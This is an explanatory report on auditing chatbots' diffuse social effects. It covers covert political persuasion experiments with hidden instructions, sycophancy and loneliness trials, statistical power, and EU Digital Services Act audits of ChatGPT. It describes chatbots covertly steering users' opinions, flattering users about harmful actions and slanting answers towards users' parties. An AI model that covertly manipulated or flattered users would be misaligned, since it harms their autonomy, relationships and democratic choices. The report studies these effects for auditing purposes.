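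The effect on an election depends on whether the individual changes favour the same party. In an electorate of 10 million people, an assistant that changed the vote of 1% would change 100,000 votes. If the changes come from random mistakes, about as many people will switch from party A to party B as from B to A. By chance the two numbers will typically differ by about the square root of 100,000, so one party will gain around 316 votes. If the assistant always favours A, that party gains 100,000 votes and B loses the same number, which would reverse any two-party result in which B would otherwise have won with less than 51%.

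The assistant changes the same number of votes in both cases, so an auditor who examined only individual users might find them equally worrying. To tell the cases apart, the auditor needs to record the direction of each change as well as its size, because an average of absolute changes would hide the net shift in votes that decides the election.

The chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever view each person held, so it pushed people in both directions. If half the country supported the policy and half opposed it, equal numbers of supporters and opponents would move towards the other side, and an opinion poll would show no change in national support. The researchers could add up the changes only because they knew which way the chatbot had argued with each person. A real political operation would be more likely to push everyone the same way, and the experiment's result suggests how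 far it might move them if people on both sides respond equally.

The number of voters a covert chatbot shifts depends on how many use it and how much of the effect lasts until election day. If it shifts 1% of its users in a country with 100 million voters, it shifts a million people if every voter uses it, but 400,000 if only 40 million do. If the chatbot then stops and 14% of the effect is left after several months, as in the follow-up by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, about 56,000 of those 400,000 people remain shifted. These estimates also assume that ordinary users talk about the policy as often as the participants did, and that the true effect is 1 point, when it could easily be zero or 3.

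Most of these corrections reduce the number, but some could increase it. People who change their minds may repeat the argument to friends who don't use the chatbot, and the 1-point estimate leaves out this kind of interference. An auditor should therefore report the effect per user along with a range of assumptions about reach and persistence, rather than a single total.

### Slant without a persuader

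A model can also slant a topic because of patterns it learned in training, without anyone writing hidden instructions. This slant may be weaker than one caused by instructions, but it is more likely to push all users in the same direction. It also reaches people more easily, since someone who asks for a summary of an event intends to read it.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, link readers' opinions to two kinds of bias in AI-written accounts of history. Latent bias is already in the model, and prompting bias comes from the instructions. An account of a past strike, for example, can be accurate in every sentence and still favour one side through what it includes and leaves out.

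Unrequested slant can also affect decisions outside politics. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The summaries described the products more positively than the reviewers had, although nobody had told the chatbot to promote them. Most people have no firm opinion about a product they have just come across, so this effect is probably larger than it would be on a familiar political issue.

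*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* reports contrary evidence. In its experiments, a model that researchers told to argue for a side moved people towards that side, but a model that discussed the issue in its natural manner had no detectable effect. This is more informative than an ordinary null result because the confidence interval for the natural model excluded the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would be of interest. It suggests that a slant an auditor can measure in a model's answers doesn't necessarily shift the views of people who read them.

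The studies may not conflict, since they differ in subject and format. A reader of a single historical summary may know nothing else about the event, while a participant in a political discussion already has opinions and can argue back.

### Weak persuasion, or too short a study

Tadepalli wrote *Where is all the AI persuasion?* shortly before Velez and colleagues published their results, and reached a similar conclusion from events outside the laboratory. He calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the AI can write long, detailed messages to participants who have agreed to pay attention, whereas real persuaders have to deal with people who ignore them.

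Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms. Tadepalli argues that if the ads had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

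This is reasonable evidence against an enormous effect, but it can't rule out one of the size Velez and colleagues estimated. Polls that miss by four points can't detect a shift of one point, and whatever caused the error could have hidden a smaller movement in the other direction. Most of the money was also spent on advertisements, which people can't talk to. The propaganda operations failed because they had no audience, but a popular chatbot already has one. The eight-week experiment is much better evidence about persuasion by a popular chatbot, because its participants were using the chatbot anyway when the persuasion occurred.

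However, it tested only one policy for eight weeks. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects of AI persuasion. The answer depends largely on how quickly each small shift fades, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose a covert chatbot adds the same small shift every week, and the total after eight weeks is 0.034 SD. Here is what happens if it continues, under three assumptions about fading:

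| What happens to each week's shift | After 8 weeks | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| It loses 60% every month | 0.034 SD | 0.04 SD | 0.04 SD |
| It loses 60% in the first month, but 15% of it never fades | 0.034 SD | 0.09 SD | 0.34 SD |
| It never fades | 0.034 SD | 0.22 SD | 1.1 SD |

If every shift fades steadily, new persuasion soon only offsets the fading, and eight weeks is long enough to see almost the whole effect. If a small part of each shift is permanent, five years of covert persuasion move people about as much as the open conversation did in the experiment. The last row is unrealistic because it leaves out everything else that influences people and assumes that the hundredth repetition of an argument works as well as the first.

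The laboratory results fit the middle row best. About 40% of the effect remained after one month, and 14% remained after 5 to 10 months. If the effect had kept fading by 60% a month, only about 1% would have remained after five months and almost nothing after ten. But these figures come from single conversations in which people heard many arguments. A passing remark by a chatbot may have no permanent effect, and replies from friends or the news may cancel the effect it does have. The eight-week result of 0.034 SD is therefore compatible with very different long-term effects, and the table doesn't show that covert persuasion accumulates.

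A longer experiment could distinguish between them. Detecting the 0.09 SD in the middle row after a year would take about 2,000 people per group, or 700 if earlier answers still predicted later ones with a correlation of 0.8. That is no larger than the existing study. But it would be difficult to keep people on an experimental chatbot for a year while companies release better ones. The researchers could also stop the covert persuasion after eight weeks and measure the remaining effect later, but it would be so small that they would need a far larger sample.

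Measuring opinions on several policies would also help. A chatbot with a general political slant will push people the same way on many questions, and averaging their answers removes some of the noise in each one. With 20 questions whose answers correlate at 0.2 with each other, a shift of 0.034 SD on every question becomes about 0.07 SD on the average, so an experiment needs a quarter as many people to detect it.

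Detecting an attempt at persuasion is much easier than measuring its effect. To check for the hidden instruction that Velez and colleagues used, an auditor could open two test accounts, express support for the policy on one and opposition on the other, and ask the chatbot for help with the same tasks on both. If the chatbot argued against both views, a few dozen conversations would be enough to show it. But the auditor would have to guess the right policy, and a chatbot might behave differently with accounts that have no history. A developer could check much faster by searching the instructions it gives the chatbot for political aims, but that wouldn't reveal a slant that came from training.

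## Chatbots, loneliness and personal relationships

Velez and colleagues knew which opinion their chatbot was meant to change. A companion chatbot has no such target, but over months it may still affect how often its user sees friends and how satisfying those friendships feel. Some studies have found that chatbots relieve loneliness and others that they worsen it, partly because the studies compare chatbots with different things.

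### Millions of conversations and a four-week trial

In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of ChatGPT's emotional effects. The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), used 25 automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, dependence on the chatbot, or the chatbot calling the user by a pet name. It also compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

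Most people used ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way, and a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. In a survey with 4,076 responses, power users were slightly more likely than other users to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of each group did. The survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, and voice mode had at first been available only on phones, so the survey could easily have missed people who talked to ChatGPT only on their phones.

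In a separate sample of almost 400,000 conversations, most classifiers found emotional signs 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. Voice may cause the difference, or people who want company may prefer to talk aloud.

In the second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot with text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice for four weeks, rather than letting them choose. They also varied whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended, which made nine combinations. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

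The latest version of the paper reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of these outcomes. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version of the chatbot they had.

The lack of a detected effect is limited evidence of safety, because the trial could have missed small differences. With about 327 people per mode, Lehr's formula puts the smallest reliably detectable difference between modes at about 0.22 standard deviations. For comparing two of the nine combinations, it is 0.38. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would make smaller differences detectable, but the trial could still miss some. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, the results also can't show whether using one made people lonelier than not using one.

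Phang and colleagues had reported a more favourable result for voice from the same trial. When they adjusted for how long people used the chatbot, voice was associated with better well-being. But people decided how long to use it after they were randomly assigned, so this adjustment can bring back the bias that random assignment removes. For example, if voice is more enjoyable than text, people may have to be lonelier to spend half an hour a day typing than talking. Voice users would then look less lonely than text users with the same daily total, even if voice did nothing for them.

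### Why heavy use and loneliness go together

Heavy use might make people lonely, or lonely people might use chatbots more. Something else, such as a break-up, could also cause both.

Suppose 1,000 people take part in a month-long study of a chatbot that has no effect on anyone. During the study, 200 of them go through a break-up, which raises their loneliness by 10 points on a 100-point scale. Half of them become heavy users, compared with a tenth of the other 800. Of the 180 heavy users, 100 have had a break-up, so the group's loneliness rises by 5.6 points on average, compared with 1.2 points among the other 820 people.

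Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not help, because the people who broke up were no lonelier than anyone else then. The chatbot could have reduced every heavy user's loneliness by 2 points, and they would still have ended the month lonelier than the light users.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a link in the opposite direction. In a week-long experiment, loneliness fell more among people who sent more messages to a chatbot. This was an exploratory result that barely reached statistical significance. Like the link in the MIT trial, it doesn't show that heavier use caused the change, because people who were enjoying the conversation may have written more.

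Following people for longer shows which change came first. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Researchers surveyed more than 2,000 people once a quarter, according to 404 Media. Loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots, and chatbot use seemed to make loneliness worse over time. The order of events is useful evidence, but something else may cause both changes. For example, a person whose marriage is slowly failing may start using a chatbot in March and feel lonelier in June because of the marriage.

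An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning how much people use AI. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The full sample was 12,365 people, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

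The people asked to chat with a chatbot became lonelier and less satisfied with life, felt more depressed and ate more dinners alone. They also spent less time with friends and family, according to Osmonbekov, but found the conversations pleasant. An auditor who relied on satisfaction ratings would therefore have missed the harm, much as OpenAI missed the harm from its April 2025 update.

This is much better evidence of cause than the link with heavy use in the MIT trial, but the effects may be small. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), calculated that 8,000 people would be enough to detect a change of 0.06 SD. The trial also can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of going over one's problems every day. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation might sometimes prolong rumination and leave someone less inclined to go out, and a private diary might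 do the same. Participants also talked to a chatbot because researchers asked them to, and people who seek one out themselves late at night may respond differently.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

The French participants used whatever tools they liked, so the trial can't show which features of a chatbot matter. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested one feature, a chatbot's tendency to affirm what users think, in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*.

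The longest of the paper's five main studies recruited a sample of Americans that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The 1,364 people in the analysis fell into four groups. Three groups each talked to a different version of an AI (sycophantic, neutral or challenging), and the fourth had no AI. All three versions used GPT-4o with different instructions. For the neutral version, a second step removed any affirming language that remained.

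People in the AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks. They picked from 16 topics, most of which involved doing something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose such topics because uncritical support could be harmful, so the results may overstate the effect of everyday use. But the AI had no memory of earlier conversations, and a chatbot with memory might have a stronger effect.

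People normally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale (0.19 SD) with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral AI. People who used the sycophantic AI also rated their satisfaction with real social interactions lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (0.20 SD). Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

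Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the AI raised the standard by which people judge their friends. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers randomly assigned the AI's style, not how understood people felt.

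An additional study with 1,099 people tested another explanation, that discussing a quarrel with a sycophantic AI makes people think worse of the other person. A single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not increase blame or make people worse at seeing the other side, compared with the neutral AI.

The evidence for the two main effects is moderate. The researchers named four primary outcomes in advance, and only the preference for AI advice changed significantly. The sycophantic AI had no detectable effect on intellectual humility, how favourably people rated themselves or how understood they felt by other people. Satisfaction with social interactions was a preregistered but exploratory measure. With about 340 people per group, both effects are close to the smallest that the study could reliably detect. Significant results near that limit tend to exaggerate the true effect, because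 the same effect would usually not reach significance in a study of this size when chance made it look smaller.

Both results also compare one AI with another, because the researchers tracked satisfaction and advice-seeking every week, while the group without AI filled in only the first and last surveys. The difference in satisfaction could therefore mean that the sycophantic AI made people less satisfied with their friends, or that the neutral AI made them more satisfied.

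### Affirmation and apologies

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combined an output test with experiments on people. The output test covered 11 models and 11,587 prompts, including requests for advice and descriptions of harmful or illegal acts. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

The 49% figure appears to be a difference in percentage points. On general advice questions, humans endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and The Decoder reports that the models' rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher. Cheng and colleagues give an average difference of 48 points for these questions, which puts the models at about 87%, more than double the human rate. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts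 where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

The researchers tested how sycophantic AI affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people read a reply to an imaginary dilemma. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI for eight turns. Some got a sycophantic version, which endorsed users about as often as leading commercial products did, and others got one that disapproved of their actions.

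After the live conversation, people who had used the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more "in the right". Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 10% lower, a difference of 0.49 points on a 7-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.75). In the imaginary dilemmas, it was 21% to 28% lower. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 50% of those given sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

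People trusted the advice less when they were told it came from an AI rather than a human, but it influenced them just as much.

These are large effects for a single conversation. But the researchers mainly measured what people said they were willing to do, and did not check whether anyone later repaired a friendship. In the live experiment, it was also unclear who had been at fault. If the participant had done nothing wrong, being less willing to apologise might be a good result.

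### Compared with what?

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin accepts that Cheng and colleagues measured the difference between a more and a less sycophantic AI. But he objects when people conclude from such results that using a sycophantic AI is worse than what users would otherwise do, which the experiment doesn't show. The less sycophantic AI in one experiment had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and few people would have taken their quarrel to such a harsh critic. Many would have asked a spouse or a friend, who might have taken their side even more readily than the sycophantic AI.

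The same objection applies to the 49% figure, since the humans in that comparison were mostly strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. Friends might affirm people more often than strangers do.

Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version in their experiments because, they explain, participants often took neutral replies as approval. The additional study by Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral AI for comparison and found no increase in blame, which suggests how much the choice of comparison could matter. The two teams asked somewhat different questions, but part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may come from the disapproving AI making people more apologetic.

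An invented example shows how one outcome can count as either harm or benefit. Suppose groups of 100 people have each hurt a friend and ought to apologise. They are alike except for where they turn for advice:

| Where they turn | Number who apologise within a month |
|---|---|
| A balanced chatbot | 55 |
| An agreeable chatbot | 40 |
| A web search | 40 |
| Nobody | 35 |
| A friend who takes their side | 30 |

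The agreeable chatbot leads to 40 apologies per 100 people, compared with 55 for the balanced chatbot, 40 for a web search and 30 for the loyal friend. If half of its users would otherwise have asked the friend, 30% nobody and 20% the web, there would have been 33.5 apologies per 100 people without it. By that standard, the agreeable chatbot does some good, because it leads to 6.5 more apologies per 100 people.

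Real studies of loneliness show a similar pattern:

| What the chatbot was compared with | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Watching YouTube for 15 minutes | Loneliness fell only with the chatbot | *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* |
| Talking to a stranger online for 15 minutes | Similar falls in loneliness | *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* |
| Writing a journal | No difference | UBC |
| Texting another first-year student | Only texting the student reduced loneliness | UBC |
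| Carrying on as usual for four weeks | Loneliness rose with the chatbot | Fréget and colleagues |

The two UBC rows come from *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC, 2026), which reports on an experiment where the researchers designed the chatbot to be an ideal supportive friend.

The baseline doesn't explain every disagreement between studies. In the week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, people who talked to a chatbot were less lonely on most days than people who kept to their normal routines. The French trial made a similar comparison but found the opposite. One likely reason is that the week-long study measured relief soon after each conversation, while the French trial measured how people felt after a month. A chatbot could make someone feel better that evening and still leave them with less contact with other people over time. The studies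 also differed in their models, instructions and participants.

### The choice between two versions

A developer usually has to decide which version of a chatbot to release, and a regulator may have to decide whether that version is acceptable. Both can decide by comparing versions. In the invented example, the balanced chatbot leads to 15 more apologies per 100 users than the agreeable one, regardless of what those users would have done without a chatbot. The fact that some friends give worse advice doesn't excuse the agreeable version.

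The French trial would be less useful to a developer making this choice, because it suggests that daily personal conversations with an AI can be harmful but doesn't show whether a different style of reply would help. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require audits of sycophancy before a model's release, and those audits would also concern the choice between versions of a model.

Users may leave a version they don't enjoy. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. If people who leave the balanced chatbot go back to what they did before, their average falls from 55 apologies per 100 to 33.5. The balanced version still produces more apologies overall than the agreeable one unless about 70% of users leave. If those users instead move to a rival that is as agreeable as the agreeable version, the balanced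 version never does worse. The developer may still lose customers, which gives it a commercial reason to choose the agreeable version.

Other decisions do require a comparison with life without the chatbot. A school considering giving every pupil a chatbot needs to know what the chatbot would replace, and so does anyone who promotes chatbots as a remedy for loneliness. Tappin points out that the same question arises under the EU's AI Act, which bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm by leading people to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". As far as he can tell, neither the Act nor its guidelines specify whether "otherwise" means no AI, a different version of the AI or another source of information.

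Researchers need separate studies, such as time-use diaries or surveys that follow the same people over time, to find out what people would otherwise do. The answer may also change as chatbots spread. Tappin imagines a future in which the friend you would have called is busy talking to a bot. Interference would then again bias an experiment that takes away one person's chatbot, making chatbots look more useful than they are, because that person's friends would still have theirs.

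### When the average is zero

Even with the right comparison, the average effect can hide serious harm. If a chatbot made 95% of its users slightly less lonely, by 0.05 SD, and the other 5% much lonelier, by 0.95 SD, the average change would be zero. Among a million users, 50,000 would be much lonelier, but an experiment that compared only averages would not detect this harm, however many people took part.

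The harm would still make people's loneliness scores more spread out with the chatbot than without it. In this example, the standard deviation would rise by about 2%. Detecting that increase would take roughly 15,000 people in each group, even if the scores followed a bell curve.

The effect is far easier to detect if the auditor knows in advance who is at risk. Suppose the 5% at risk are people who live alone and have recently lost a partner. By Lehr's formula, detecting an effect of 0.95 SD takes only 18 people per group. An auditor could recruit 36 such people directly, or find about that many in an ordinary sample of 720.

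The auditor has to define the group by something that was true before the experiment began. Heavy users are an obvious group to examine, since Phang and colleagues found that a few people account for much of the emotional use. But if the two versions attract different people to heavy use, comparing the heavy users of each version reintroduces self-selection. It is safer to compare people who were already heavy users before they were randomly assigned a version.

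### The danger of searching for a harmed group

If auditors don't know who is at risk, they may be tempted to test every group they can think of. Suppose a chatbot affects nobody, and the auditors test 20 separate groups, such as widowers, students and night-shift workers, at the usual 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Testing four outcomes for each group means running 80 tests, so the auditors should expect about four false findings. Some will look like harm and others like benefit, and it is easy to invent a convincing explanation for either. A company could use the same method to find a group that its product appears to help.

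One remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. With 20 tests, auditors can divide the 5% threshold by 20 and accept only results below 0.25%. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at about 5%, but each test then needs nearly twice as many people to have the same power. Cheng and colleagues used a less strict correction across their outcomes, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. Auditors can also search one half of the data for groups that seem affected, then test only the strongest candidates in the other half.

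Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered their subgroup tests and found no sign that the effects were concentrated among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. They conclude that sycophancy can affect even the median user.

That conclusion is plausible, but tests of differences between subgroups have low statistical power. If researchers split a sample in half and compare the effects in each half, the difference must be twice as large as an overall effect to be equally detectable. With 340 people per group, a simple comparison can reliably detect an overall effect as small as 0.22 SD, but a difference between subgroups only if it is about 0.43 SD or larger. People with few friends could have suffered twice the average effect without the study detecting the difference.

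The people most at risk may also never have joined the study. Participants came from an online research panel, and most completed 12 scheduled conversations in three weeks, which someone in a severe crisis might not manage. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 Claude conversations. If the same share applied to people, a study of 1,364 would include only four or five severely vulnerable people, spread over four groups. A researcher could deliberately recruit more, but it would be hard to justify giving half of them an AI designed to agree with whatever they say.

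## Audits and data access for outsiders under European law

Much of the evidence so far came from companies that studied their own products, or from researchers who worked without a company's cooperation, using browser extensions, public posts or a chatbot of their own. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, gives outsiders another way to get evidence. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess their effects on society, pay for an independent audit every year and give data to researchers. In August 2026 the EU added ChatGPT to this group, although the strictest duties don't apply to it until January 2027.

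### How a social effect becomes something to audit

The strictest rules cover services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Four articles of the Act matter most for diffuse effects:

| Article | Who has to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | The company | Assess the "systemic risks" of its service at least once a year |
| 35 | The company | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
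| 37 | An auditor whom the company pays | Check every year whether the company has met its obligations |
| 40 | The company | Give data to researchers who study the risks |

The systemic risks in Article 34 include the spread of illegal content, as well as harm to elections, public security, fundamental rights, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. A service could therefore pose a systemic risk even if each output looked acceptable on its own, and the company has to look for that risk.

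However, the Act names kinds of harm without setting a limit on any of them. For example, it doesn't specify how much lonelier a service may make its users, or how much it may influence how they vote.

The company chooses its auditor, but the auditor can't have sold it other services related to the audit in the previous year, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. An auditor who can't examine something, or can't reach a conclusion about it, must explain why in the report. If the auditor recommends changes, the company has a month to say how it will make them or why it won't.

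This works well for duties that an auditor can verify directly, such as keeping a public archive of advertisements, but less well for effects on people. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot company has dealt with the risk to users' mental well-being. The company shows that it consulted doctors, wrote a risk assessment, counted conversations with signs of distress and trained a new model to respond better. The auditor can confirm all of this without learning whether the chatbot makes people lonelier.

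The company might also present an experiment that found no effect on loneliness. If the experiment had 175 people per group, it could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 SD. But unless someone has decided whether 0.1 SD is acceptable, the auditor has no standard for rejecting the experiment as too small. The auditor will probably give a positive opinion on the company's procedures or no opinion on the effect. This supports critics' worry that audits will turn into paperwork, and stricter rules on auditors' independence wouldn't solve the problem.

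### Researchers' access and the fine against X

Article 40 lets researchers collect data that is already public on a service and apply for data that only the company holds.

For private data, a researcher applies to the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, which for many American companies is Ireland. The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed who funds the work and can keep the data secure. It then sends the company a request. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. If it does, it must suggest another way to meet the request.

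Detailed rules for these applications took effect on 29 October 2025. They list A/B test results among the data that researchers can request. Companies rarely publish these results, although they are often the only randomised evidence about a product in normal use.

*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports on an early project in which the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is using its access to study AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. The project examines whether these summaries threaten media pluralism by taking readers away from news sites. The effect is diffuse because a news site loses only one visit when a person reads the summary and doesn't click.

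The Commission, the EU's executive, has also enforced the right to public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. It found that X's terms barred researchers from collecting public data themselves and that X's application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The other breaches concerned X's blue checkmarks and its advertising archive. Two months earlier, the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok also made it too hard for researchers to get public data.

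The fine shows that the right can be enforced, but it came about two years after the Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, and a chatbot may change several times in that period.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". It was the first AI chatbot to receive this designation, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026).

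ChatGPT had clearly passed the threshold. Its search feature had 120.4 million average monthly users in the EU by October 2025, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), and OpenAI later reported 159.1 million. It was harder to decide whether a service that writes an answer instead of listing links is a search engine. *Searching for Answers* argued that the law should look at what the service does for its users, and the Commission reached a similar conclusion. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web while responding to prompts.

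This leaves some doubt about whether the conversations that matter most for diffuse effects are covered. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to forgive a friend, for example, will probably get an answer without a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the 159.1 million search users are only part of ChatGPT's EU audience, and that the designation doesn't appear to separate its functions. They think the chat function may count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment, but this is unsettled. If it doesn't count, auditors could examine how ChatGPT chooses and cites news sources, but might have no clear mandate to check whether it flatters people about their quarrels. The Commission may settle the matter itself, since it can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and, where applicable, related systems.

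OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. The first audit report will come later. The Commission designated the first group of large services in April 2023, and their first audit reports came out 19 months later, in November 2024. On the same schedule, ChatGPT's first audit report would come out around March 2028.

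### The AI Act and California's SB 53

Two newer laws, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, deal specifically with advanced AI. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, calls them the most meaningful rules on AI testing but says that both depend mainly on companies' own assessments. The company runs the evaluation, chooses the method, defines the harmful behaviour and publishes its safety framework without needing anyone else to confirm it. Belli co-founded Twitter's team for machine learning ethics and later worked on researchers' access under the DSA.

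The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to society as a whole, and the Commission can evaluate a model itself. California's SB 53 is much narrower because it concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that made ten million people slightly lonelier would fall outside that definition, however serious the total harm.

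In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required outside audits of AI models (Erikson, 2026, *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*).

The DSA therefore fills a gap, but it fits imperfectly with the other rules. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* notes that OpenAI now has two overlapping but different sets of duties in Europe. The DSA also carries large penalties, with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

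### Why chats are harder to study than feeds

Researchers can study a social media algorithm partly from the outside by collecting public posts and recording which ones it promotes. Belli points out that a conversation with a chatbot is visible only to the user and the company. If a chatbot gives 10,000 people the same bad advice in separate conversations, none of them knows about the others, whereas anyone who sees a false post can report it.

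The DSA's right to access public data is much less useful for studying chatbots than for studying social networks. Researchers can send a chatbot their own questions, but the answers may differ from those that regular users get.

Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy measured this difference just before the US midterm elections in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent political questions through each person's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated on a seven-point scale how far each answer favoured either party. The judges were not told which answers had used memory.

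ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so a difference between two answers doesn't prove that memory mattered. The researchers measured this variation by comparing the two memory-off answers. Answers with and without memory differed by about 0.1 points more than the two memory-off answers did. With memory on, the answers also moved 0.10 SD towards the user's own party.

These are small, preliminary results, but they show what other audits can miss. If Democrats get answers that lean slightly Democratic and Republicans get answers that lean equally Republican, the average across all users shows no slant. An auditor who tests a new account, or queries the model through its programming interface, won't find the slant either. Searching for obvious endorsements wouldn't help, because the judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote, and the slant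 seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

The extension sent questions that the researchers had written, so the study shows what these users would have been told if they had asked them. To learn what users normally ask, outsiders need the users' own conversations.

### A year of conversations from 74,000 people

The largest such collection comes from Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*. From July 2025 to June 2026, 73,852 members of a US research panel chose to give researchers access to their ChatGPT conversations. The Lebanese broadcaster Al Jadeed reports a total of about 40 million messages in 3.9 million conversations. The published figures cover 3.4 million conversations by 65,689 adults. A language model assigned each conversation one of 28 main subjects based on the user's messages.

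Health was the most common subject, at 10.2% of conversations. A classifier that flagged any health content, including emotional support, put the figure at 22%. OpenAI estimates that just over 5% of messages worldwide are about health care, according to The Independent's *Over 40 million using ChatGPT for health advice, report finds*. All of these figures may be right, because they count different things. A long conversation about a tax return that included one question about a headache would count towards the 22% but not the 10.2%, and would add only one message to OpenAI's count. An auditor who compared the Rutgers and OpenAI numbers without checking the definitions might wrongly accuse OpenAI of understating health use.

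The most relevant finding for an audit concerns trust. The project's working paper, *The elusive verification* (October 2026), studied how people respond to ChatGPT's answers about politics. Users reacted to an answer in only 19% of political conversations. They asked for evidence in 0.22% of them and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. They disputed an answer in 1.6%, according to Al Jadeed, and in 80% of these disputes they mostly asserted a view they already held.

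The data don't show that people believe whatever ChatGPT tells them about politics, because someone who reads an answer and ignores it looks the same as someone who accepts it completely. A person who doubts an answer can check a newspaper or ask a colleague without leaving any trace in the conversation. Over half of the political conversations were also about personal matters, such as the user's own taxes or benefits, and a person who asks how to fill in a form may find out whether the answer was right when they submit the form.

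The lowest figures also depend on a small number of conversations. About 7.8% of conversations, or roughly 265,000, involved politics, government or law. If the working paper used the same set, 0.22% is about 580 conversations. Many of these could be false flags, as with the rarest categories in the Claude study, but that would only make the true figure lower.

### Who shares their conversations

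The Rutgers researchers warn that their panel may not represent all American users, Al Jadeed reports. The panel is far larger than those in most chatbot studies, but its size can't correct for bias in who joined.

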